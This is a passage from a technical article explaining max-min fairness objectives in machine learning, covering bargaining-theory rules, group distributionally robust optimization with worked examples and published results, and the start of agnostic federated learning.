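# Max-min egalitarian objectives in machine learning: from group robustness to MaxMin-RLHF

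## What a max-min rule compares

Max-min egalitarian objectives are training objectives in machine learning that score a model by its result for the group it serves worst. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples, which can be low even when the results for a small group are very bad. Under a max-min (or minimax) rule, the designer instead chooses the option whose worst-off party has the highest utility or, equivalently, the model whose worst group has the lowest loss. Researchers have used such rules to train image classifiers, models shared among many phones or hospitals, and language models that learn from annotators who disagree.

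A max-min rule compares groups by a number that measures how well each one is doing. The obvious choice is the raw loss, but a designer could also use the improvement over some starting point, the distance from the best result the group could have had, or the fraction of the possible improvement that the group received. These four measures can each lead to a different model on the same data.

### Losses, groups and achievable results

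A loss function $\ell(y, f(x))$ gives a penalty for the gap between a model's prediction $f(x)$ and the true answer $y$. Squared error is a common choice. A group $g$ is a set of cases with its own distribution of data $P_g$: the patients of one hospital, say, or the annotators who share a taste. The group's loss is the average penalty over its cases,

$$R_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\ell(Y, f(X))\right],$$

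and the worst-group loss is the highest of these averages. Some of a group's loss may be irreducible, meaning that it remains even under the best possible model because the group's data are noisy.

Training selects $f$ from a model class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear functions of the inputs or all settings of a neural network's parameters. Each model in the class produces a list of losses, one per group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) calls the set of all such lists the feasible risk set. Because the groups must share one model, lowering one group's loss past a certain point raises another's.

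### Where the rule comes from

The max-min rule comes from social choice theory, the part of economics that studies how to rank outcomes for many people at once. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) describes a family of views on which the goodness of a situation depends only on the utilities of the people in it. Utilitarians add up those utilities. On another such view, only the utility of the worst-off person counts. Sen remarks that people often attribute this criterion to the philosopher John Rawls, but Rawls measured advantage by social primary goods rather than utility.

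Sen's argument against maximizing total utility carries over easily to training. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a second person does. Someone who divides a fixed income to maximize total utility will give the disabled person less money, because the money produces more utility elsewhere. The disabled person then has a lower income and also gets less utility from it than the second person would. Average-loss training similarly favors whatever change lowers the total loss most, which tends to favor large groups and groups whose loss is easy to reduce.

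Sen's worst-off criterion has no starting point. Bargaining theory, which studies agreements among parties, starts from the disagreement point. This is what each party gets if no agreement is reached, and any party can bring it about alone by refusing. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses the example of a country negotiating its accession to the European Union. If the talks fail, the country stays out and the old tariff stays in place.

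Han and colleagues apply this to training. Groups take the place of the parties, and the utility of group $g$ under a model $f$ is its negative loss, $-R_g(f)$. The disagreement point has coordinates $-R_g(f_0)$, where $f_0$ is a baseline model that the designer fixes beforehand. They also define an ideal point, which gives each group the best result it could get if the model were trained for that group alone. Its coordinates are $-R_g(f_g^*)$, where $f_g^*$ is the model in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest loss for group $g$. Normally no single model reaches the ideal point, since each coordinate comes from a different model.

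Han and colleagues recommend a baseline that is trivial and easy to interpret, either the overall mean in a regression or the overall rate of positive cases in a classification task. An already deployed model with fewer inputs can also serve. They advise against a model that already reflects a compromise among the groups, such as an ERM model trained on everyone's data, because a group content with that compromise would have no reason to bargain.

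### The four rules

With these pieces the four rules are short. The level rule compares raw losses:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_g R_g(f).$$

The gain rule compares improvements over the baseline:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \min_g \left[R_g(f_0) - R_g(f)\right].$$

The regret rule compares shortfalls from each group's ideal:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_g \left[R_g(f) - R_g(f_g^*)\right].$$

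The relative-improvement rule divides each group's gain by the largest gain that was possible for it, which has to be above zero. Write $G_g(f)$ for group $g$'s gain over the baseline under model $f$. The largest possible gain is then $G_g(f_g^*)$, and the rule is

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \min_g \frac{G_g(f)}{G_g(f_g^*)}.$$

Each rule has a counterpart in the older literature. Han and colleagues call the level rule Rawlsian, the kind of loose usage that Sen complained about. The gain rule corresponds to the egalitarian solution in bargaining theory, the highest point at which all parties' utilities are equal. Saglam, an economist, credits its characterization to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). The regret rule corresponds to the equal-loss solution that Chun proposed in 1988. The relative improvement rule corresponds to a solution from Kalai and Smorodinsky's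 *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), which showed that it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms in two-party problems. Han and colleagues show that this solution gives both parties the same fraction of their possible gain.

Real negotiators argue about which of these to use. Nalebuff (2019) describes a deal with a partner 2,000 times the size of his own side. The partner could buy ingredients at lower prices, which would save $5 million. Negotiators can divide such a sum according to what each side gains or what each side gives up relative to its ideal outcome. Nalebuff observes that when these methods lead to different splits, each side will pick the one that favors it.

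### One parameter, two groups

A small invented example makes the differences visible. None of the works named here contains it, and the arithmetic is original. A model has a single adjustable number $t$ and serves two groups, with losses

$$R_1(t) = (t-1)^2, \qquad R_2(t) = (t-3)^2 + 3.$$

Group 1's loss is lowest at $t = 1$, where it is 0. Group 2's loss is lowest at $t = 3$, where it is still 3 because the group's data are noisy. At the baseline, $t = 0$, the losses are 1 and 12, so group 1 can gain at most 1 unit and group 2 at most 9.

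Group 1's gain is $2t - t^2$ and group 2's is $6t - t^2$. Group 1 gains less for any positive $t$, so the smallest gain is largest where group 1's gain peaks, at $t = 1$. Relative improvement divides group 2's gain by 9, and the two groups' relative improvements are equal when $2t - t^2 = (6t - t^2)/9$, at $t = 1.5$. The regrets are $(t-1)^2$ and $(t-3)^2$, which are equal at $t = 2$. The levels are equal when $(t-1)^2 = (t-3)^2 + 3$, at $t = 2.75$.

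| Rule | $t$ | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Gains (1, 2) | Regrets (1, 2) | Relative improvement (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0%, 0% |
| Gains | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1, 5 | 0, 4 | 100%, 56% |
| Relative improvement | 1.5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.75, 6.75 | 0.25, 2.25 | 75%, 75% |
| Regrets | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0, 8 | 1, 1 | 0%, 89% |
| Levels | 2.75 | 3.06 | 3.06 | −2.06, 8.94 | 3.06, 0.06 | −206%, 99% |

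The level rule leaves group 1 with a loss of 3.06, much worse than its loss of 1 at the baseline, before any training. This happens because group 2's loss cannot fall below 3 whatever the model does, so group 1's loss does not affect the rule's choice until it reaches about 3. Whether this is a defect depends on what a unit of loss means. If a loss of 3 is as bad for a member of group 2 as for a member of group 1, then group 1 is no worse off than group 2 at $t = 2.75$, and the rule has done what Sen's worst-off criterion requires. If the 3 units are only noise in the recorded answers, the rule has made group 1 worse off because of measurement error.

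Under the regret rule, group 1 ends with the same loss it started with, but only by coincidence. The rule ignores the baseline, so if the baseline had been $t = 0.5$, group 1 would have started with a loss of 0.25 and still ended with a loss of 1. *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* (Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil, 1992) pointed out this general weakness of the equal-loss solution, which can leave a party worse off than no agreement would. The gain and relative-improvement rules cannot leave any group worse off than the baseline as long as the baseline is one of the available models, because choosing it would guarantee every group a gain of zero.

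The gain rule also behaves oddly here, giving group 1 its best possible outcome, at $t = 1$, simply because that group had so little to gain.

### Zero points and units

Utility scaling is the choice of zero point and unit that makes one group's number comparable with another's. Adding the same constant to every group's loss, or multiplying every loss by the same positive number, changes none of the four answers. Doing either to only one group's loss can change them. In the table below, the baseline and the ideal are converted along with everything else.

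| Change | Levels | Gains | Regrets | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to one group's losses | can change | same | same | same |
| Multiply one group's losses by a positive number | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Choose a different baseline | same | can change | same | can change |
| Remove unchosen models, so that one group's ideal gets worse | same | same | can change | can change |

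In the example, subtracting group 2's irreducible 3 units moves the level rule from $t = 2.75$ to $t = 2$ and doesn't change the other rules. Multiplying group 1's losses by nine lowers the level rule to about $t = 1.72$ and moves both the gain rule and the regret rule to $t = 1.5$, the value the relative improvement rule already gave. The gain and regret rules agree because both groups now have 9 units to gain. Each group's gain and regret therefore sum to 9, so maximizing the smallest gain also minimizes the largest regret.

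So the result depends heavily on the unit. A designer can make the regret rule give any $t$ strictly between 1 and 3 by multiplying group 1's regret by $((3-t)/(t-1))^2$. Sen raises a similar worry about utilitarianism. One can always scale people's utilities so that equal marginal utility stands for equal social importance. Maximizing the sum then looks unobjectionable, but according to Sen this is only because so little content is left in it. A max-min rule with freely chosen units has the same problem, because the moral judgment is made in choosing the units, where it is harder to see.

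Bargaining theorists disagree about whether utility numbers carry a meaning that a rule ought to respect. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views. On the first, the numbers only encode a party's preferences, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fits this view. On the second, they measure something real, such as willingness to pay, and the egalitarian and equal-loss solutions rely on this. Kıbrıs supports the first view by noting that many payoff functions represent the same preferences over risky prospects, so the choice among them should not affect the outcome. In his accession example, the Union's payoff is $1 - t$ and the candidate's is $t$, where $t$ is here the tariff rate, and both get zero if negotiations fail. Equal gains put the tariff at one half. If the Union's numbers are doubled, which leaves its preferences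 unchanged, equal gains put the tariff at two thirds, while the relative-improvement rule keeps it at one half.

Training losses can have concrete or arbitrary units. A rate of missed diagnoses is concrete, since ten more missed per hundred patients means the same thing in either group. A score that a model has learned from one group of annotators' comparisons is closer to arbitrary, and there the case for relative improvement looks strong. When the units are concrete, relative improvement discards information about size. In the two-group example, moving from $t = 1.5$ to $t = 2$ raises group 1's loss by 0.75 units and lowers group 2's by 1.25. Relative improvement counts this as a large setback for the worst-off group, but someone who considered the units meaningful might well think it a good trade.

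Relative improvement is immune only to shifts and multiplications. If the designer scores both groups by the square root of their mean squared error, which is common practice, the relative-improvement answer drops from 1.5 to about 1.37. The level rule's answer stays the same, because taking square roots never changes which of two losses is larger.

The ideal point also makes the answer depend on models that are not used. The textbook chapter *Axiomatic bargaining* (2013) contrasts plain egalitarianism, which takes the highest feasible equal utilities, with relative egalitarianism, under which comparing two outcomes requires knowing the whole feasible set. In the example, removing every model with $t$ above 2 raises group 2's best achievable loss from 3 to 4. The relative-improvement answer then shifts from 1.5 to about 1.43, although 1.5 is still available.

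That case is less artificial than it looks. Kıbrıs defines a party's best payoff only over agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point, whereas Han and colleagues take the best over the whole model class. Above $t = 2$, group 1 does worse than at the baseline, so Kıbrıs's definition excludes exactly those models and gives 1.43, while Han and colleagues' definition gives 1.5. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if a group's ideal model lay far outside the set that the other groups would accept.

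### Pareto optimality and leximin

All four answers in the example lie between $t = 1$ and $t = 3$, where any change that helps one group hurts the other, so none of them is wasteful. With more groups or less well-behaved losses, an answer can be wasteful, and two standards are in use for ruling this out. A result is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for every group. It is strongly Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for some group and worse for none.

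A max-min rule guarantees only the weak kind. Suppose one model gives three groups losses of 5, 4 and 1, and another gives them 5, 2 and 1. The worst loss is 5 in both cases, so the level rule ranks the models equally, and a designer who follows it may end up with the first even though it benefits no group. Leximin selects the second model because it maximizes the worst-off party's result, then breaks ties by maximizing the second-worst-off party's, and so on. Sen stated the rule for utility levels, but it can also be applied to gains, regrets or fractions. In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) derived it for bargaining among any number of parties, once their utilities have been normalized. Because leximin only breaks ties, it would leave the level rule at $t = 2.75$ and group 1 at 3.06.

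### Four questions for every method

A method that trains for the worst-off group has to settle the following, whether or not its designers say so.

1. Who counts as a group? If the two groups above were the same size and the designer merged them, there would be only one average left to minimize. The max-min rule would turn into average-loss training, with $t = 2$.

2. From what starting point does the method measure a group's benefit? The level rule uses none. Where there is a baseline, a poor choice can settle the outcome in advance: with $t = 2$ as the baseline, any other model makes one of the groups worse off, so both the gain rule and the relative-improvement rule stay at 2.

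3. In what units does it compare groups, and do those units mean the same thing for each of them?

4. What keeps one group from controlling training? In practice many methods work through group weights, numbers adjusted during training that say how much each group's loss counts in the next update. Han and colleagues do this for nonlinear models: after a warm-up on the average loss, each step raises the weights of the groups with the lowest relative improvement. In the two-group example a weight of $w$ on group 1 and $1 - w$ on group 2 leads to $t = 3 - 2w$, so one can read off how much influence group 1 has under each rule. It is one eighth for levels, one half for regrets, three quarters for relative improvement and the whole for gains. Under the level rule noise can take away even the eighth. If group 2's irreducible loss were 4 instead of 3, the answer would be $t = 3$, group 2's own ideal,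 and group 1's weight would be zero.

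## Group distributionally robust optimization: the worst of several labelled groups

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) applies the level rule to neural networks. The designer labels the groups beforehand, and training minimizes the highest raw loss among them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They wanted to stop networks from relying on spurious correlations, patterns that predict the right answer for most of the training data but have no real connection to it. If most pictures of waterbirds in a dataset have water in the background, a network can do well on average by classifying the background, but it will then fail on the few waterbirds that stand on land.

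### From single examples to groups

Distributionally robust optimization is older than its use with groups. The designer specifies a set of data distributions that the model might face after training (the uncertainty set) and minimizes the loss under the worst of them. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied sets containing every distribution within a certain statistical distance of the training data, and proved that for classification this achieves almost nothing. If the loss is the error rate, the worst distribution moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. The classifier with the fewest errors on the training data therefore also has the fewest in the worst case, at least until the worst-case error reaches 100%. Hu and colleagues concluded that the set should reflect some structure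 in how data shift.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) used topics as that structure. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. Training on the same mix for the worst mixture of topics lowered the 43 by 5.5 points. Unlike standard group DRO, the method capped how far a topic's share could rise above its share of the training data, and subtracted an estimate of each topic's difficulty from its loss.

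Sagawa and colleagues allow every mixture of the $m$ groups. Write $q_g$ for the share of group $g$, where the shares are nonnegative and sum to one. The objective is

$$\min_f \max_q \sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(f).$$

No mixture of groups can have a higher loss than the worst single group, because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses. Putting all the weight on the worst group gives that group's loss. If two groups have losses of 1 and 4, an even mixture has a loss of 2.5, a 20:80 mixture has 3.4, and only the second group by itself has 4. Minimizing the highest loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimizing the worst-group loss.

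This guarantees that the model's expected loss on any future mix of the groups cannot exceed its worst-group loss, provided that the distribution of data within each group stays the same. That condition matters, because *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that even modest changes in which members of a minority group go into training and which into testing can severely degrade existing robust methods.

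### The algorithm

An obvious way to train would be to find the worst group at each step and update the model on that group only. The algorithm of Oren and colleagues worked in roughly this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
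2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a smoothed version of selecting the worst group. Every group still influences the model, but groups with higher losses influence it more.

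The two-group example from the previous section can illustrate two rounds. The first round starts at $t = 2$, where average-loss training ends up if the groups are equally large. The losses there are 1 and 4. Both weights start at 0.5, and both step sizes are 0.1. For simplicity, suppose each draw gives exactly the group's average loss.

Suppose the first round draws group 2. Its loss of 4 multiplies its weight by $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, from 0.5 to 0.746. Rescaling the two weights to sum to 1 makes them 0.401 and 0.599. Group 2's gradient at $t = 2$ is $-2$, so $t$ rises by $0.1 \times 0.599 \times 2$ to about 2.120.

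The second round draws group 1, whose loss is now 1.254. The group's weight grows by a factor of only $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$, and the two weights become 0.432 and 0.568 after rescaling. Group 1's gradient is 2.24, so $t$ falls by $0.1 \times 0.432 \times 2.24$ to about 2.023.

After one update from each group, $t$ is slightly closer to group 2. On average, it keeps moving that way while group 2 has the higher loss. The average update is zero only at $t = 2.75$, where the losses are equal and the weights are one eighth and seven eighths.

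Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges under certain conditions. Take the average of the parameter values over $T$ rounds, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss of this averaged model exceeds the lowest achievable. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}.$$

Here $B_\ell$ is an upper limit on the loss, $B_\nabla$ limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and $B_\Theta$ limits the size of the parameter vector. The loss must be nonnegative and convex in the parameters, and the set of allowed parameters must be convex. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of groups, so going from 4 groups to 64 requires at least 256 times as many rounds to keep the same bound.

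The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem does not cover the experiments. The case for using the algorithm on neural networks is therefore empirical. It behaved well in the experiments, and its running time was within 5% of that of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

### How the groups are built

In the main experiments a group is a combination of the correct label and an attribute that a network might use as a shortcut. Two labels and two attribute values therefore make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets:

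| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | a negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |

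The researchers made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The shortcut in MultiNLI arose by accident, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words like "never" to make a contradiction. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the two image datasets and the language model BERT on MultiNLI.

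### Why the objective sometimes changes little

Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves group DRO little training loss to reduce in any group. With standard settings, average-loss training reached at least 99.9% training accuracy even in the worst group of each dataset. On new data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% with average-loss training and 76.9% with group DRO. It was 41.1% with both methods on CelebA, and 65.7% and 66.4% respectively on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues call the two methods similar here, which seems fair for CelebA and MultiNLI but less so for Waterbirds.

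A model with zero loss on every training example has zero loss for every group, so it minimizes both the average loss and the maximum group loss. In the terms of the previous section, it has reached the ideal point, and the level, gain, regret and relative-improvement rules would all accept it. The small groups do badly later because what the network learned about them fails to carry over to new examples, which the training loss does not measure.

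The remedy is to prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong $\ell_2$ penalty or by stopping training early. The penalty adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they trained for one pass through the data on the image datasets and three passes on MultiNLI. Each cell in the table gives worst-group test accuracy, first for average-loss training and then for group DRO.

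| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Regularization alone lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. When a network cannot fit every example, average-loss training leaves errors where they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% under average-loss training but was 97.5% under group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of average-loss training.

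Later papers also report that the method depends on regularization. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that group DRO lost 10.3 points of worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, when they allowed only weakly regularized models. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also states that minimizing the worst-group training loss does not make a model robust on test data unless weight decay (the $\ell_2$ penalty) is tuned.

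### Adjusting the weights or fixing them

A designer who worries about small groups could simply give them more weight from the start. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a version of this in which training draws from each group equally often. For every method they searched over penalty strengths and stopping times, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data held back for tuning). Worst-group test accuracies are in percent, with standard deviations in parentheses:

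| Dataset | Average-loss training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, reweighting provided most of the improvement. If the errors are independent, group DRO's remaining lead is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, so neither lead is very secure. On MultiNLI, reweighting did slightly worse than training without it, apparently because it emphasized the rare group too much. Reweighting relies on group size, which is a poor guide to difficulty, while group DRO responds to each group's loss.

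If the loss is convex, better fixed weights could in principle have done as well. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in this case, for some set of fixed weights, the max-min solution is among the minimizers of the weighted loss. But finding those weights requires solving the max-min problem, so this doesn't save any work.

Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Suppose only three models are available, with losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two groups. The max-min rule selects the middle model. But under any fixed weights, one of the outer models has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so the middle model is never selected. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample with a continuous parameter, where the best worst-case loss is 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

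### The group adjustment

Even with strong regularization, some groups lose more accuracy than others between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the loss was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore conceal unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on the size of the group, $n_g$:

$$\min_f \max_g \left[\hat R_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right].$$

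Here $\hat R_g$ is the group's average loss on the training data, and $C$ is a constant that the designer tunes. The square root comes from statistical theory, where bounds on the gap between training and test loss typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With $C = 2$, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the largest group, which has 3,498 examples.

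This changes the utility scale by moving the zero point of each group's loss by a different amount. The extra term is constant, so it doesn't affect any group's gradient. It changes training only through the group weights, which treat small groups as if their training losses were higher. As the previous section showed, the level rule is sensitive to such shifts. In average-loss training, the term would have no effect because it would only add a constant to the total.

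With the strong $\ell_2$ penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, removing more than a third of that group's errors, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points and average accuracy fell by 0.1. The adjustment rests on a prediction about test loss rather than a view that small groups matter more, but its size is only a heuristic, and too large an adjustment favors small groups outright. At $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the model did better on waterbirds on land but worse on the larger groups.

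### What the method assumes about groups and units

Whoever chooses the attribute decides who counts as a group. The correct label is also part of the definition, so blond men and dark-haired men are separate groups in CelebA. The max-min rule serves here mostly as a tool for finding a better classifier. Waterbirds on land have no interests for the rule to protect, and even the blond men mainly represent cases where a shortcut fails. The rule becomes one about fairness when membership in a group affects how well a model serves someone.

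The designer needs a group label for every training example, although the model never receives it as an input. In an appendix, Sagawa and colleagues tested imperfect labels. For CelebA, they replaced the male/female attribute with a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as smiling and eyeglasses. Together with hair color, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. This is encouraging, but it is a single experiment, and the substitute was close to the real attribute. Guessing the groups would be much harder with no idea of the shortcut, so other researchers have tried to train without group labels. Listing every suspected attribute also causes a problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers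 through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that groups shrink with each additional spurious correlation, and that a handful of examples covers the variety within a group poorly, however much weight they get.

Group DRO has no disagreement point. Its objective does not depend on how well a group did under an earlier model or how well it could do under a model of its own.

Group DRO measures how badly off a group is by raw cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This loss is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when a confident mistake leaves it at 0.01. A few such mistakes can give a group the highest average loss even if another group has more wrong answers. The published tables all report accuracy, so the worst group in them may not be the one with the highest loss.

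Little prevents one group from controlling training, since the step size $\eta_q$ determines how fast the group weights move but not how far. If one group's loss stays highest because its labels are noisy, that group can receive nearly all the weight. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels.

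### How it compares with simpler methods

The most damaging comparison for group DRO came from Idrissi and colleagues. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. One of their rival methods was group subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest and then trains in the ordinary way. They also added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments. Worst-group test accuracies were:

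| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO beats average-loss training on Waterbirds by 1.6 points here, compared with almost 28 in the original paper. The gap shrank mostly because the baseline did far better, so some of the original gap may have come from tuning. However, baseline results vary a lot between papers, and other researchers later got 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA with average-loss training.

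Subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, less than 5%, and still gets the highest score on that dataset. On MultiNLI it also keeps less than 5% of the data, but scores 9 points below group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the shortcut in MultiNLI is mild. Only about 7% of its training examples contain a negation word, so a network must learn other features anyway, and it needs the discarded data to learn them. Group DRO can correct a small imbalance without discarding so much data.

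A second alternative to group DRO retrains only the network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a network from average-loss training that had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds. It scored 93.7% when tested on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. The network had evidently learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer put too much weight on the background. They retrained that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was then 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, against 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. The method needs group labels only for the validation data, and the retraining takes minutes.

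Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer can help even when the retraining data are unbalanced. They found that the benefit came mainly from better group balance in the retraining data. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, a subtle effect of how networks represent examples they have already seen. Without better balance, they found no improvement over average-loss training. Both of group DRO's main rivals thus rely on balance, which does not require a max-min objective.

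All these comparisons had more minority examples for tuning than a practitioner could expect. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds validation set more balanced than the training data, and they warn that tuning would be noisier otherwise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) instead used small datasets in which the shortcut was as strong in the validation data as in the training data, which made tuning unreliable. Methods that analyze which features a network uses and then correct the network generally beat both group DRO and last-layer retraining. However, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to an already biased model, while its designers intended it to be used from the start of training.

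Researchers still use group DRO when they have labels for all the training data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to clinical data, grouping patients by which tests doctors ordered. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies it to language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In the language-model experiments, standard group DRO lowered validation losses relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and a variant that limits how much extra weight a group can receive lowered them by a further 34.4% on average. That figure comes from the variant's own developers, but it suggests that standard group DRO performs worse in practice because it lacks such a limit.

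## Agnostic federated learning: one model for every mixture of clients

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many devices, called clients, such as phones or sensors. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), a server sends the current model to a sample of clients. Each client trains it for a while on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models. The server usually gives more weight to clients with more examples, so the result roughly minimizes the average loss on everyone's pooled data.

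Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question minimizing the average loss over pooled data. Whether a phone's data enter the pool depends on accidents, such as whether it is charging and online. They imagine a pool dominated by expensive phones. Technical people make up 70% of those phones' users but only 5% of the users of most other phones. A model fitted to this pool would suit users of expensive phones rather than phone users in general.

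Their alternative treats the future mix of clients as unknown. Write $R_k(f)$ for the loss of client $k$ and $\lambda_k$ for its share of the future mix. The objective is

$$\min_f \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(f),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a set of permitted mixtures that the designer chooses. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, this is the group DRO objective with clients in place of labelled groups.

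### Narrowing the permitted mixtures

If $\Lambda$ contains only the mixture found in the training data, the rule is ordinary average-loss training. Sets between these extremes give compromises. In the two-group example from the first section, group 1's loss is lowest at $t = 1$ and group 2's at $t = 3$, with 3 units of irreducible loss:

| Permitted weight on group 1 | $t$ | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 |
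|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| anything | 2.75 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

In the first three rows, group 2 gets as much weight as the set allows. In the last row, its weight stops at seven eighths because the losses are equal at that point.

Mohri and colleagues have a statistical reason for narrowing the set. If client $k$ has $m_k$ of the $m$ training examples, the skewness of a mixture is

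$$\mathfrak{s}(\lambda) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k/m}.$$

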